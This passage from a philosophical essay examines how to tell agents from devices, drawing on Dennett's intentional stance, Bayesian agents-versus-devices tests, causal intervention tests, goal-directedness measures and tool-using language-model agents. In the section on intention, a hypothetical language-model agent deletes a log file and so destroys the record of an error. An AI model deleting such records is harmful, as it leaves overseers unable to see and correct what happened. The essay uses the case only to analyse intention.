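In Montreal, Clémence Bergerot applied the three conditions to reinforcement learning. Facal reports that she found rudimentary forms of all three, but considered them limited because designers set the system's goals and boundary. Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, who are also shaped by biology and upbringing. For example, people don't choose to feel hunger, and most learn from others what to be ashamed of.

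Enactivists can accept this. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an individual's identity never forms in isolation, and that a norm may originate in society. The individual must still take the norm over, act on it, and be affected by success or failure. A child who learns honesty from her parents can later feel that a lie has damaged who she is. The warehouse robot's goal also comes from outside, but the robot is not affected when it misses a delivery.

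This seems the right way to draw the distinction, because if goals had to originate within the agent, nobody would have any. But it means an artificial system could acquire goals of its own through a change in its circumstances. If the warehouse's owners repair robots that deliver on time and scrap those that do not, a robot's continued existence depends on its deliveries. Its information about addresses would then probably be meaningful to it by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, taken over years.

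An enactivist will say that the robot's owners maintain it, whereas an organism maintains itself. Yet a farmer may keep a sheep alive in much the same way, feeding it and treating its illnesses for as long as it produces good wool. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the difference that matters is that the sheep's body also turns grass into its own tissue. This explains why the sheep has needs that do not depend on the farmer, but it less clearly explains why a robot that adjusted its behaviour to avoid being scrapped would have no goal at all.

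## Telling agents from devices by observing behaviour

Most of the accounts discussed so far require us to know how a system works inside, how it learned or what keeps it in existence, but an observer often has only a record of what the system did. People readily attribute goals from behaviour alone, for instance when they see a stranger running after a bus, and Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this practice.

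### Dennett's stances and real patterns

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) discusses systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and similar states to them. It distinguishes three ways of making predictions. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. In the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as rational and work out what it would do, given what it believes and wants.

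A method of prediction can be useful without describing anything real, so Dennett needs to say what the intentional stance describes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers with the example of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black and white bars, with a few dots out of place, the sender can instead give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. Listing nine exceptions takes about 90 bits, since identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

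Dennett applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Patterns of cells in this world can form a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. An observer could predict the program's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by asking which move is best. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. He thinks we save work in the same way when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them.

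Dennett also thinks two different patterns in the same behaviour can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to Ella. They disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. Dennett holds that if both predict well in the long run, and neither can improve by studying the failures, no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. An interpretation must still predict well to be acceptable, and the patterns astrologers see in events fail this test because people can't profit by betting on them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises the position as saying that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer is an objective fact.

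### Comparing two explanations

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance. In their terms, we describe a device by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and applies Bayes' rule:

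P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, if the system is an agent, and M_d is their probability if it is a device. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered agent and device equally likely. Since we can't predict an agent's outputs without specifying its goal, M_g is a mixture, or weighted average, over many hypotheses about the goal. M_d is a mixture over possible rules.

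The system in their experiments is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a maze containing four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle responds only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move. There are six kinds of square and four possible last moves, so a rule has to specify a response in 24 contexts. If each response is fixed, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ such rules.

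The observer starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 in every context. If the triangle turns left the first time it meets some context, the probability of left in that context rises to 2/5, and after a second left turn it rises to 3/6. Six left turns in six visits therefore have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84, compared with 1/4096 if each move kept a probability of 1/4. The device mixture predicts well when the triangle keeps responding to the same context in the same way.

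If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square. The agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Since the observer does not know ε, they average over all values from 0 to 1, and then over the four goals. Suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each of them the only best move towards the magenta balloon. The probability of these moves is 1/21 if magenta is the goal, and about 1/84 after averaging over the four goals. If two of the 20 moves are mistakes, the probability falls to about 1/144,000, which is still far higher than the one in a trillion that guessing would give.

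Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, −ln M, so a lower number means a better explanation. The probabilities in the last column follow from the formula.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Under 1 in 100 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
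| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon (shortest route 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Over 99.99% |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Under 1 in 100 billion |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

For the straight run, the two numbers differ by 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the moves are 944 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945. The slow journey to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because blue is hard to reach and even an inefficient route there is better evidence of a goal than of a reflex.

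We can connect these numbers to Dennett's criterion, because a negative log likelihood also measures the length of a description. Dividing it by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it to bits. Listing the triangle's moves one by one takes 2 bits per move, so the 25 steps of circling take 50 bits. The device description takes only 26 bits, but the agent description takes 54, which is longer than the list, so the agent description does not capture a real pattern.

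Listing the random run takes 200 bits, while describing it as the behaviour of a device takes about 204 and as that of an agent about 208. Neither description is shorter than the list, so neither captures a pattern. The formula still gives "device" a probability of 92 per cent, because it leaves out the possibility that both explanations are wrong. A high probability of being a device may therefore mean only that the device explanation is slightly less bad than the agent one.

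### Switching goals

In another run, the triangle heads towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. The device explanation scores 64.49. The explanation that the triangle is an agent with a single goal scores worse, at 92.14, because many of the moves are mistakes whichever balloon was its goal. By this comparison, the probability that the triangle is an agent is about one in a trillion.

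People often change their minds on the way somewhere, so Orseau and colleagues also tried a model in which the agent can switch goals. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), so switches become less likely as the run goes on. With this change, the agent explanation scores 30.30, and the probability that the triangle is a device falls below one in a hundred trillion. The moves are the same in both calculations, and the conclusion reverses because the observer now assumes that agents can switch goals.

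Each switch of goal carries a penalty, so a model that allows switching cannot fit every path well. At step 20 the penalty is about 4.4, the sum of ln 21 for the change and ln 4 for the choice of a new goal, whereas guessing a move adds only 1.39. A model that explained every step by a new goal would therefore do worse than chance, and the improvement from 92.14 to 30.30 is good evidence that the triangle's path has two purposeful parts.

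### Stones, thermostats and a Go network

Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because they think we can describe every physical system as an agent or as a device. How much sense each description makes depends partly on the observer's background knowledge and computing power. They illustrate this informally with three of Dennett's examples.

Newton's laws predict the parabola that a thrown stone follows. Attributing to the stone a goal of reaching the ground does not explain why it takes that path and not another, so the stone is better described as a device. A thermostat is on the borderline between device and agent, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

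Their third example is the policy network from AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind Go program. The network can play at a high level without any search. Describing it as a device would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. On this test, something can be an agent even if it produces each move in a single pass, with no interval in which to hesitate.

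Many people will think the verdict on the thermostat is too generous. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that we should use intentional concepts only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Someone who wants to catch a train may run, call a taxi or ask a neighbour for a lift, and these actions seem to have nothing in common apart from the goal. A thermostat does the same thing by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already unifies its behaviour without any mention of what it wants. This "unity condition" is a sensible addition, since a short description of a goal has little value if the mechanical description is just as short.

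### What the observer has to supply

The observer affects the result most obviously through the choice of prior probabilities. Suppose that only one in a thousand of the triangles an observer meets is an agent. The straight run to the magenta balloon still favours "agent" by 944 to 1, but the probability is now about 49 per cent instead of 99.9. This problem is minor, because a longer record of the same kind would soon outweigh the prior.

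However, a longer record cannot make up for a goal that the observer never considered. The experiments allow only four goals, all of them balloons. The agent mixture therefore contains no goal of avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to attribute this goal to the wall-following triangle.

The circling triangle shows how much this matters. Suppose we add a fifth goal, "go round this circle clockwise", which the general framework allows because a goal can reward any sequence of moves. If each of the 25 steps is the only best move for this goal, the agent explanation has a probability of 1/5 × 1/26, or a score of about 4.9. The device explanation scored 18.01, so the odds would now be about 500,000 to 1 that the triangle is an agent.

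Orseau and colleagues could answer that such a goal is contrived and deserves less weight than one-fifth. In an ideal version of their method, a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. "Device" would then win again only if the circling goal took more than about 21 bits to describe. But description length depends on the language used, and the goal might take very few bits to describe in a language with a short word for circling.

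The ideal version has a further difficulty. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that works out the best route to the magenta balloon and follows it. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the extra length of the planning program, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. They point out that everything might then look like an agent, since their formula doesn't penalise agents for the computation that planning takes. To compensate, they suggest changing the weight of a goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They offer no independent reason for that particular number, so in this version the line between agents and devices is partly set by hand.

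The observer also has to know what the system believes. The general framework lets an agent be uncertain about its surroundings and learn about them, but the experiments assume that it knows the whole maze. If a triangle wrongly believed that a corridor led to the blue balloon, it might walk into a dead end, and the calculation would count each of those steps as an error. To allow for false beliefs, the observer would have to consider combinations of beliefs and goals, many of which could fit the same path.

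*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the related problem of how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. All three goals would lead to the same moves in a maze with one piece of cheese, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour there which goal the mouse has. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues could accept this, and Dennett would presumably add that how well a given model fits is an objective matter.

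The objection that some goals fit any behaviour does not affect Orseau and colleagues' test. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) repeats the point that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, and Rajcic and Søgaard similarly imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, where every strategy is equally good. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, such a goal makes all four moves equally probable, so it predicts no better than guessing and does not support the claim that the system is an agent.

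### Block's look-up table

An observer who sees only behaviour cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that one such system can be intelligent and the other not. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the reply. After the person's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

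The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a programmer would already have thought of that pun and put it on the list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He does not require the processing to resemble ours, since Martians could think very differently and still be intelligent.

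The list would be impossibly long. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, giving 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one logically possible counterexample refutes a definition. The reply is good, but it has less force against a test that produces probabilities. An observer who knows that nobody could build the machine can reasonably ignore it when judging a real system.

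Smaller versions are harder to dismiss. Block suggests combining a modest table with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which responded to key words such as "father" with stock remarks. The combination might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track in a long test.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the fault is in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One apparent fault is that the machine could not answer a question about events since the programmers made the list. Block answers that an intelligent castaway could not either, and this seems right about knowledge of the news.

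Orseau and colleagues' test would probably classify Block's machine as an agent, for the same reason as the Go network. Writing out the table would take an astronomical amount of space, while "it tries to reply sensibly" takes one line. Orseau and colleagues need not regard this as a mistake, since they compare descriptions of behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the machine. Dennett likewise holds that a pattern can be real whatever process produced it. By contrast, he says, Fodor would accept beliefs as real only if the pattern also appeared in brain structures.

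But we usually want to know whether the system in front of us has the goal, and another of Block's examples shows why behaviour may not reveal this. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who knows enough chess will predict his moves very well by assuming that he is trying to win. The pattern is real, and the grandmasters do choose the moves in order to win, but Jones only copies them. The look-up table is similar, except that the programmers did their thinking in advance. A behavioural test can show that something chose the outputs for a purpose without showing where that choice was made.

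### Later work and trained systems

Several later papers use the intentional stance without trying to sort systems into agents and devices. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that updates its beliefs and acts optimally on them. It does not compare how well different stances predict. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one must choose actions without seeing the full state of the world.) McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define states that combine features of beliefs and desires, and show how to update them as evidence arrives. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that one can generally interpret a system as an agent in many ways. This agrees with what Dennett says about Ella, but it means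 that finding such an interpretation does not distinguish agents from anything else.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, noted that the 2018 test had been tried only in small grid worlds, and they applied a different method to larger systems. They generated 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions. In half of them they computed the best policy for randomly chosen rewards, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the policy having come from the first group. The most useful feature for classification was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which was less often for optimal policies than for random ones.

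They also applied the idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies on mathematics problems using feedback on every fragment of text, and others using feedback on only one random fragment in each sequence, which they regarded as similar to pursuing a distant reward. A classifier using the copies' internal activity could separate the two kinds, even among models trained on a different set of problems. It placed models that received feedback on ten fragments per sequence in between.

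This is evidence that the type of training can be detected, but it is weak evidence about goals. Giving feedback on only one fragment makes feedback rarer, but it does not obviously reward a model for looking further ahead. The classifier also uses internal activity, so Xu and Rivera were no longer judging behaviour alone in the language-model experiment.

Everitt and colleagues took a more behavioural approach in 2025. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that Everitt's group estimates what a system is capable of, then compares its performance on a task with the best those capabilities allow. This separates a system that cannot reach a goal from one that does not use its abilities to pursue it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably distinct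 from performance and generalises across tasks.

The 2026 paper also lists what is needed to identify a system's goal from its behaviour. The observer would have to see everything relevant and be able to design new environments, and the system would have to pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to those environments. Orseau and colleagues' observer only watches, so it cannot find out whether the triangle would change course if someone moved the magenta balloon.

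## Telling agents from devices by intervention

Suppose a triangle is moving toward a balloon, and someone moves the balloon. If the triangle changes course to follow it, the triangle was probably heading for the balloon. It may only have been following a route that ended at the old spot if it continues there anyway. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

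Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe could be mistaken for an agent. The rock would not grow if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The test also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of that choice is already so short that adding a goal cannot shorten it.

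### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse's choice of direction, D, affects its position, X, which affects whether it gets some cheese, U. A causal graph represents these as nodes joined by arrows, D → X → U. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability p and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left.

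The graph then gets a second node for each variable, representing the mechanism that sets it. These mechanisms are the slipperiness of the ice for X, the placement of the cheese for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the decision rule changes.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
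|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese chooses right in the first case and left in the other two. In the last case it aims left so that the ice will carry it to the right. Its rule depends on both p and q, so the experimenter draws arrows from those two mechanisms to the mechanism for D. These arrows run against the order of events, since the choice comes before the slip and the cheese.

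Further experiments separate ends from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse also stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it was adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U the goal. Experiments like these also help with Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of whether a mouse wants cheese or an end to its hunger. One could offer cheese that does not satisfy hunger and see whether the mouse still goes to it after learning this.

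The mouse must have a chance to find out what has changed, so the experimenter would keep a change in place over many trials and look at how the mouse behaves once it has finished learning. If the change were made without warning in a single trial, the mouse could respond correctly only by luck.

### Rewiring the heater

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat does not adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

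Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent, but they generally do not count the finished policy as one, because its weights are fixed. Butlin disagrees. He holds that a trained network's outputs are still actions if the right kind of learning explains them, so his test depends on how the system came to behave as it does rather than on how it would behave if things changed.

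However, fixed weights do not always prevent adaptation. If engineers trained a network on both ordinary and reversed heaters, it might learn to switch the heater on briefly, detect which way the temperature moves, and act accordingly. It would then cope with the rewiring without any change to its weights. Miehling and colleagues build on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe a "functional agency" that comes in degrees and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. The thermostat meets only the first requirement. Miehling and colleagues also distinguish systems that adapt by using the current context, as the network would, from those that update their own parameters, as some robotic grippers do when a finger becomes less responsive.

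Including the creation process has odd results in biology. If soot darkens the trees in a wood, birds eat the pale moths and the population becomes darker. If colour stopped affecting survival, the population would stop adapting to the trees. The moths' colour therefore passes the same tests as the mouse's choice, and the population seems to count as an agent that decides on its colour. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives correct results, but in the proof they assume that only decisions respond in this way. Someone who thinks natural selection makes no decisions will reject that assumption.

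### What adapting reveals

A system that adapts well enough must contain a lot of information about its surroundings. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They show that, under certain assumptions, knowing a system's best policy under every mixture of local changes to its environment is almost always enough to work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its goal.

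The mouse example shows how this is possible. Suppose that p is 0.75, the cheese is normally on the right with probability 0.9, and the experimenter moves it to the left with probability m. If the mouse knows these probabilities, it should choose right as long as 0.9(1 − m) is above 0.5, so it will switch to left when m passes 4/9. An observer who did not know the normal probability could calculate it from the switching point as 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

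This result connects agency with intentionality. A system that adapted perfectly could not be merely reacting, because its policies would contain a model of the world that an observer could infer from them. Burge could still ask whether the system itself represents the world or whether the observer merely infers facts from its behaviour, as one infers past weather from tree rings. The theorem also describes an ideal case, since real systems adapt to only some changes.

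### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The procedure finds no agent in essentially the same causal model of a mouse if no node is labelled as a mechanism. It also gives only a yes or a no, whereas MacDermott and colleagues want an answer that comes in degrees.

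Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better than chance one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes either towards it or away. The prediction comes from an imaginary goal-seeker that makes some mistakes:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

U(a) is the value of move a for the goal, and the sum runs over all the moves available. β sets how reliably the goal-seeker chooses well, from pure guessing at β = 0 to no mistakes as β becomes very large. We use whichever β predicts the real mouse best, and then compare with chance:

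Score = average of [ln P(a) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of options. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best-fitting goal-seeker predicts every move with certainty, and the score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 75 per cent of the time, the best-fitting goal-seeker does too, and the score is 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2, or about 0.13 nats, which is less than a fifth of the maximum.

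MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system towards it. When they made 10 per cent of the system's moves random, it scored 2.4 for the goal set by the environment, and when they made half of them random it scored 0.20. They also tested systems that played perfectly. As they enlarged the target from one square to three, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. (Scores add up over a series of decisions, so they can be much higher than 0.69.)

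A thermostat does very well on this measure. It turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, so it always makes the better of two choices and scores 0.69 each time. After the rewiring it always makes the worse choice, but the basic measure still gives it 0.69, since a system that reliably defeats a goal is as predictable as one that reliably serves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a minus sign. The thermostat's score would then go from 0.69 to −0.69 and stay there, while a person working the switch by hand would soon be back near 0.69. Scoring a system again after a change would therefore combine this measure with Kenton and colleagues' test, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar as future work.

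The score also depends heavily on the variables used to describe the goal. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score if its goal can be defined as doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its output text would not be informative.

### Language models building towers

To compare a language model's performance with its abilities, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a ratio:

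Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres high on average, a model's abilities would allow 17, and it builds one of 16.5. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

The models worked in a simulated world with three to five blocks. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements gave a better estimate. In another task they knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third they had to build those towers, while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared. The last task combined all of this. The researchers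 estimated each model's abilities by giving it the parts of a task separately, such as finding the height of one block.

The eight models tested came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all have since been replaced by newer ones. None fully used its abilities on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure several times, but did not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the metric reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

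Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue other goals at the same time. If its developers had trained it to keep its answers short, for instance, it would have a reason to take fewer measurements.

These experiments change the task around an ability, which reveals gaps that a success rate alone would miss. However, they measure how fully a system pursues an assumed goal, not whether the system is an agent. A short program that measured every block 50 times and stacked the two tallest would get a full score on the first task, but it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test if someone changed the rules so that the lowest tower won.

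### Intention

An action usually has many effects, and a system may have aimed at only some of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward, MacDermott, Everitt and others, 2024) defines intention in terms of an agent's reasons for its decision. Roughly, to test whether an agent intended an outcome, we suppose the outcome was guaranteed whatever the agent did. If some other action would then have been just as good by the agent's own standards, the outcome was one of its reasons for acting.

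Suppose a language-model agent deletes a log file, which frees disk space and also destroys the record of an error. We could repeat the situation with plenty of free space. If the agent now leaves the file alone, it had deleted the file to free space. We could also arrange for the record to disappear whatever the agent does. If it still deletes the file, losing the record was probably a side effect. If an agent has two reasons and either would be enough, removing them one at a time would change nothing, so we would have to remove both together.

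This account is consistent with Anscombe's view of the man at the pump, who would stop if the tank were going to fill anyway. Unlike Davidson's, it does not require the agent to have language. But it applies only to a system we have already modelled as making decisions in pursuit of a goal, so we can use it to identify what an agent intends but not to determine whether something is an agent.

### Three classes of information processing

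Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour can mislead us about what produces it. They propose a condition on a system's internal workings that is necessary for agency but not sufficient, and they sort systems into three classes:

- Class I: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The output R is the input I, scaled by a factor α that does not depend on the input, plus random noise ε. Simple reflexes are an example.
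- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed transformation T changes the input in a way that cannot be undone, and the system may have a memory. Kagan and colleagues suggest blindsight as a possible example, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they are not aware of seeing.
- Class III: the transformation itself changes as a result of the system's own activity. Only these systems can be agents.

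Kagan and colleagues put the classic on/off thermostat in Class I, but they also list "bang-bang" thermostats, which work the same way, in Class II. The thermostat is not an agent under either classification, but Class II seems right because the heating can be on when the room is at 12 degrees or at 17, so we cannot recover the input from the output.

The line between Class II and Class III is harder to draw, because a system's class can depend on what we choose to call its rule. A neural network that is still learning seems to belong in Class III, because its weights change with experience. It also fits Class II if we treat the weights as part of its memory, since a single fixed rule (the learning procedure) then takes the current weights and input and produces an output and new weights.

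### Whether intervention escapes the observer's choices

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency involves such choices. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, treat adaptivity as a separate condition, and claim that each holds only relative to a frame of reference.

The boundary has to be chosen first, because a person exploring with a stick can count as a system with or without the stick. Whether something is the source of its own action depends on which causal variables we include. Whether it has a goal depends on which goals we accept, since even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of outputting 20 degrees. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes count. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive in one sense, but it is also a fixed rule. Abel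 and colleagues argue this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

Kagan and colleagues reply that agency would then belong to our perspective and not to the system, but this does not follow. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, so whether it is poisonous depends on which animal we mean. Once we specify the animal, the answer is a fact about chocolate. Similarly, once we specify that we mean the thermostat without its designers, and that the change is a rewired heater, it is a fact about the thermostat that it does not adapt.

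Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. Adding the cheese and repeating the experiments corrects this mistake by showing that position was only a means, so the richer model is better, not just different. MacDermott and colleagues' model without mechanisms is similar, because it leaves out the experiments that would have shown that the mouse can adapt. Intervention therefore reduces a serious weakness of judging from behaviour alone, which is the observer's freedom to choose the goal.

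Intervention does much less to settle where one agent ends and another begins. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for reinforcement learners in which one part, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed graph shows two agents with different goals, since the critic aims only to make accurate estimates. A coarser graph shows one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate. But their procedure also treats a human and a robot that share a goal as a single agent, and they consider this an error.

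We can use experiments to find out how each of these candidates responds to a change, but not to settle which one our question is about. For a trained network with fixed weights, that choice may determine whether we classify it as an agent or a device. Someone deciding whether to install the network will want to know how it copes with changes by itself, while an explanation of why it pursues what it does has to include its training.

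## Language models that use tools

When a person asks a language-model agent to tidy a folder, at least three things might be the agent. The first is the trained network, a fixed function that turns text into probabilities for the next word. The second is the character that appears in the text, such as a helpful assistant who writes "I'll check the dates first". The third is the whole loop, in which software repeatedly calls the network, stores its notes and carries out its commands.

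### Network, character or loop

Engineers call the software around the network a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of the task. It can add abilities that the network alone lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once a harness made them reason explicitly and check their moves. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the stored notes to a notebook that someone consults so regularly that it serves as memory. Some philosophers count such a notebook as part of the person's mind.

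The network by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next, so if an agent needs goals that outlast a single reply, the loop is a better candidate than the network. List reaches a similar conclusion about free will. He attributes it to the whole choice-making system rather than to the computer that runs it, just as we say that a person, rather than their brain, makes a choice.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest that we understand a model's conversation as role-play, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. An actor who plays Macbeth talks about killing the king without planning to kill anyone. One network can write as a cautious librarian in one conversation and a reckless pirate in another, so a wish that the pirate expresses is not obviously the network's wish. But the pretence matters less when a model uses tools,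 because its actions then have real effects. If an actor playing a burglar really carries off the jewels, we still need an account of who took them.

### How the loop works

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals, and then repeats four steps:

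1. Observe: the software records what happens near the agent as English sentences in a file, the memory stream.
2. Reflect: the file soon becomes long, so the network rates the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It then writes general conclusions, for instance about the agent's values and relationships.
3. Plan: the network uses all this to write a detailed plan for the day, which also goes into the file.
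4. Act: the agent follows the plan, or revises it if something unexpected happens, and its actions lead to new observations.

One agent's starting text included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into the plan. These agents ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but an agent that repairs software follows the same steps when it reads an error report, makes notes, plans a change, edits a file and runs the tests.

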